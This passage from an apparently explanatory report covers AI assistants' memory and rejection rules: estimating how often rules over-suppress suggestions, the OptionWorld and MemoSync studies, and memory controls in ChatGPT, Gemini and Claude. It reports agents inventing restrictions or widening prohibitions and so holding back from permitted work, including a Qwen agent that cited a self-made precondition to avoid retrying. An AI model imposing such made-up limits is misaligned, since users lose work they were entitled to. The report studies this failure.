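The builder can then show users a small random share of these withheld suggestions. Suppose a type of rule withholds 1,000 suggestions across many users, and the program shows 50 of them anyway, each as one line beside the finished work. If users accept 15, the estimated over-suppression is 30 per cent, which suggests that about 285 of the 950 still hidden would also have been welcome. With only 50 shown, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 19 to 44 per cent. The test also shows users 35 suggestions they don't want.

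The choice has to be random. If the program shows only the suggestions that look most promising, the estimate will be too high. It can show some kinds more often than others, provided it knows the probability *pᵢ* of showing each one and corrects for it:

estimated share = (1/*N*) Σ *aᵢ*/*pᵢ*

Here *N* is the number of withheld suggestions, the sum runs over those the program showed, and *aᵢ* is 1 if the user accepted and 0 if she didn't. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 suggestions concern time zones, where the library is most useful. The program shows a fifth of these, and users accept 12 of the 20. It shows one in fifty of the other 900, and users accept 2 of the 18. The corrected estimate is (12/0.2 + 2/0.02)/1,000, or 16 per cent. Without the correction, 14 acceptances from 38 suggestions shown would give 37 per cent.

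A builder can learn more from this method about a type of rule than about any one user. If a rule withholds the library from the developer 20 times a year, offering it in 5 per cent of those cases means one offer a year. Some rules should be left out of the experiment altogether. Nobody should show betting tips at random to a person who has banned them, or run a forbidden command to test whether the user objects.

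For those rules, the builder can ask a sample of users afterwards: "Last month this rule kept the library out of these three tasks. Would you have wanted it in any of them?" Asking doesn't interrupt the user's work and can't install anything by mistake. But the answers are hypothetical, as in the Android study, and many people won't reply. Suppose 200 users get the question, 60 answer, and 15 of those say yes. That is 25 per cent of those who answered, but the share among all 200 could be anywhere from 7.5 per cent, if the other 140 would all have said no, to 77.5 per cent, if they would all have said yes.

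The program can also test a new rule more easily before it takes effect, by running it silently for a few weeks and recording what it would have blocked while the assistant goes on making suggestions as before. If the developer accepts something the rule would have blocked, the rule is too broad. She has to put up with the old suggestions a little longer, so this test suits rules inferred from clicks better than rules she typed.

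### Restrictions that assistants invent

*OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test that scores results, provides some evidence on over-suppression. It had six AI systems work as personal assistants in eight simulated lives, each lasting 60 days. Every life contained 24 problems for the assistant to discover and deal with before a deadline, such as an insurer listing a premium as unpaid after the bank had issued a receipt. Each system went through every life three times, and 2,096 of the 3,456 attempts at a problem failed.

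The researchers set aside 160 failures caused by ordinary limits, such as a used-up quota, and sorted the remaining 1,936 by main cause. Self-imposed restrictions caused 366 of these (18.9 per cent). Only missing information (30.2 per cent) and failing to take or adjust an available action (21.3 per cent) were more common causes. The records didn't establish a cause for another 21.3 per cent.

The 18.9 per cent figure covers cases where the agent invented a precondition, or widened a prohibition, and explicitly gave that as its reason for waiting or holding back. The users hadn't rejected anything, so the figure doesn't measure how often assistants over-apply users' rejections. It is also a share of failures; as a share of all attempts, it is 10.6 per cent. The share of classified failures ranged from 2.4 per cent for Astra, which ran in a different set-up from the others, to 29.8 per cent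 for Qwen.

One case looks very much like a badly inferred rejection rule. Qwen sent a request about a rent review, and the simulated system rejected it because the evidence didn't match the procedure. Qwen guessed that a record was missing and saved a note to try again once a companion entry arrived. Five days later, it gave the lack of that entry as its reason for not trying again, although the rejection had never required one. A test that only checked whether the agent obeyed its saved rules would have counted this as full compliance.

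In a follow-up experiment, the researchers tested the effect of correcting such a note. They gave another model, Qwen3-Max, a false note forbidding contact with people it was allowed to question. The model made permitted inquiries in 5 of 60 trials with the original note, and in 8 of 60 when the note was reworded without changing its meaning. When they corrected the note to allow inquiries and forbid only making commitments on the user's behalf, the model made inquiries in all 60 trials. It also made no contact in 360 trials where contact was forbidden, so the correction hadn't simply made it more likely to contact people regardless of the rules.

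The note wasn't the only influence, because the model began asking again when the researchers reordered the records and told it that a temporary wait was over, even with the false note still there. But the note alone, with no filter to enforce it, had stopped nearly all the permitted questions. A note reading "no date libraries", when the developer meant "no date libraries in the shop", could have much the same effect on her assistant until somebody reads and corrects it.

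### An interface for checking each rule

*MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to get developers who use coding agents to do that reading. Each memory has a personal, project or single-session scope, which the developer can change by dragging the memory from one column to another. The system asks for approval before storing anything new. Before each piece of work, it lists the memories it would give the agent and the expected use of each, and the developer can remove any of them.

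While the agent works, it cites the memories it is using, and the user can stop the agent with a button. Afterwards, a separate model call reviews the exchange and gives each memory one of four verdicts: the agent violated it, it shaped the work, it didn't apply, or it had no visible effect. A "Where used" link leads to the evidence. In the paper's example, a shop stores prices as whole cents, and the agent charges a test order of $12.50 as "12.5" instead of "1250". The review flags this even though the agent never mentioned the rule.

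The developer can then click "Enforce this next run", which guarantees that the agent will have the memory in its context for the next piece of work. The audit then checks the result. In this report's terms, the memory becomes a note that only the user can remove. Despite its name, the button doesn't block anything, so the developer would still need a filter to keep the library out.

The audit is also better at catching violations than at catching over-suppression. If a rule about date libraries wrongly kept one out of the small script, the verdict would probably be "shaped", the same as when the rule works properly. The developer would have to follow the link and notice the problem herself, though she would know which rule to check.

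The team tested the system with 132 people who had used AI coding assistants. Each person built parts of two rental websites over four sessions that took about two hours in total. A third used *MemoSync*, a third had an automatic memory that they could change only by asking the agent, and a third shared a plain text file of notes with the agent.

| Average result | *MemoSync* | Automatic memory | Text file |
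|---|---|---|---|
| Match between stored content and what the person wanted stored | 88.0% | 77.6% | 66.2% |
| Accuracy of the person's beliefs about the stored content | 93.6% | 87.1% | 76.2% |
| Points scored for the finished software | 59.8% | 47.7% | 51.1% |
| Times the person inspected the memory | 70.3 | 7.3 | 8.7 |

People with the text file could read and edit all of it, yet they had the least accurate idea of what it contained. Giving users access to their rules is evidently not enough to keep them informed.

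The results for scope are weaker. *MemoSync* did better than the text file at storing memories with the scope people wanted, but its advantage over the automatic memory was too small to rule out chance. The two websites were so similar that carrying a memory from one to the other rarely did harm. The web shop and the small script would be a harder test. The study also compared whole systems, so we can't tell whether the approvals, the citations or the audit caused the improvement. No participant had a year-old rejection to reconsider.

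### What current products let users change

The big chat assistants now let users look at what they remember, in different ways:

| Assistant | What the user can see | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A summary of what it remembers and, in the older version, a list of saved memories | Correct the summary, edit or delete saved memories, delete everything in the summary |
| Gemini | A summary sorted into categories such as work and preferences, with a history of changes | Edit or remove details |
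| Claude | Memories arranged by topic | Edit or delete any of them, pause memory or erase it |

Gemini's memory summary is the newest. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, reports that Google officially limits it to adult subscribers in the United States, although it also worked on a free account abroad. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) describes the view of Claude's memories organized by topic. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026) adds that users can't control memory separately for chats and for Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer jobs.

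OpenAI says that ChatGPT's summary may leave things out. That would be a serious weakness for binding rules, because a rule missing from the summary could still shape the answers. Deleting something completely can also take several steps, since a saved memory remains after the user deletes the chat it came from, and the same information may be in a file or a connected app.

In Deltarune's thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, on OpenAI's forum, people who had stored exact working instructions also complain that a summary makes them less precise, and that they can no longer find and fix the one that is wrong. One of them asks for a way to pin a memory so that ChatGPT can't rewrite it. An OpenAI representative replied that the summary isn't meant to replace saved memories. These are a few dissatisfied customers, but their request makes sense for rejection rules, because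 a summary such as "Prefers to avoid outside code" can't replace an entry that names the library, the project and the date of the click.

Two of the products also give some indication when they used a memory. ChatGPT may list sources under a reply and lets the user mark one as not relevant, though OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor. Gemini usually adds a "Your saved info" label, which Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* says can be wrong. The developer would also need to know what a rule had excluded from an answer, which neither feature explains.

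If a user allows Claude to remember sensitive topics such as health, it shows a notice each time it saves something about one, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. New rejection rules could use a similar notice. Showing "Saved: no date library in the web shop" after the developer's click would let her correct the rule's scope while she still remembers what she meant.

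### Whether people read the list

The little evidence available suggests that people seldom review such lists unprompted. *MemoSync* began with interviews with 12 developers who regularly used coding agents. Eleven rarely looked at individual memories, ten usually checked them only when a result went wrong, and none had kept them up to date. One opened his agent's memory during the interview and found more than a thousand lines. In the experiment, people with the automatic memory or the text file inspected it about twice per session but made less than one change on average over all four sessions.

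The participants were all programmers, and the experiment lasted an afternoon at most. Users of a shopping assistant might check even less often, or they might care more about what a company has recorded about them. But people who check only when something goes wrong will rarely catch a rule that withholds too much.

*MemoSync* got participants to do ten times as much inspection, mainly by interrupting their work with review prompts. They didn't report a heavier workload, and there was no detectable difference in the time they took. That is encouraging, but two hours is too short for the prompts to become tiresome. When nine developers used the system on their own projects for a week, some already wanted fewer confirmations for simple instructions and clearly stated preferences. Review also helped one of the nine, who left the agent working while writing a paper and came back to find that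 the audit had flagged an ignored instruction that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

A reasonable compromise is to show the user a few rules instead of expecting her to read 50. The program can rank them by the harm they may be doing, *n*(1 − *p*)*L*, where *n* is how often the rule withheld something last month, *p* is the chance that it is still right, and *L* is the harm done by one mistake. If all mistakes are equally harmful, a rule that acted 30 times and is 90 per cent likely to be right (3 expected mistakes) should come before one that acted twice and is 50 per cent likely to be right (1 expected mistake).

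The builder should also test how well users review the rules. Volunteers could get a list of 30 of their own rules, 5 of which the builder has deliberately made too broad. The builder would then count how many of the 5 they correct and how many of the other 25 they delete by mistake.

User review can change which system makes fewer errors in the 100-task test. If reviewing the list removes half of the errors caused by stale rules, the enforcing system's total falls from 34 to 25, below the note-reading system's 28. But if users also delete a few rules they still want, and violations rise from 4 to 7, the two systems tie at 28.
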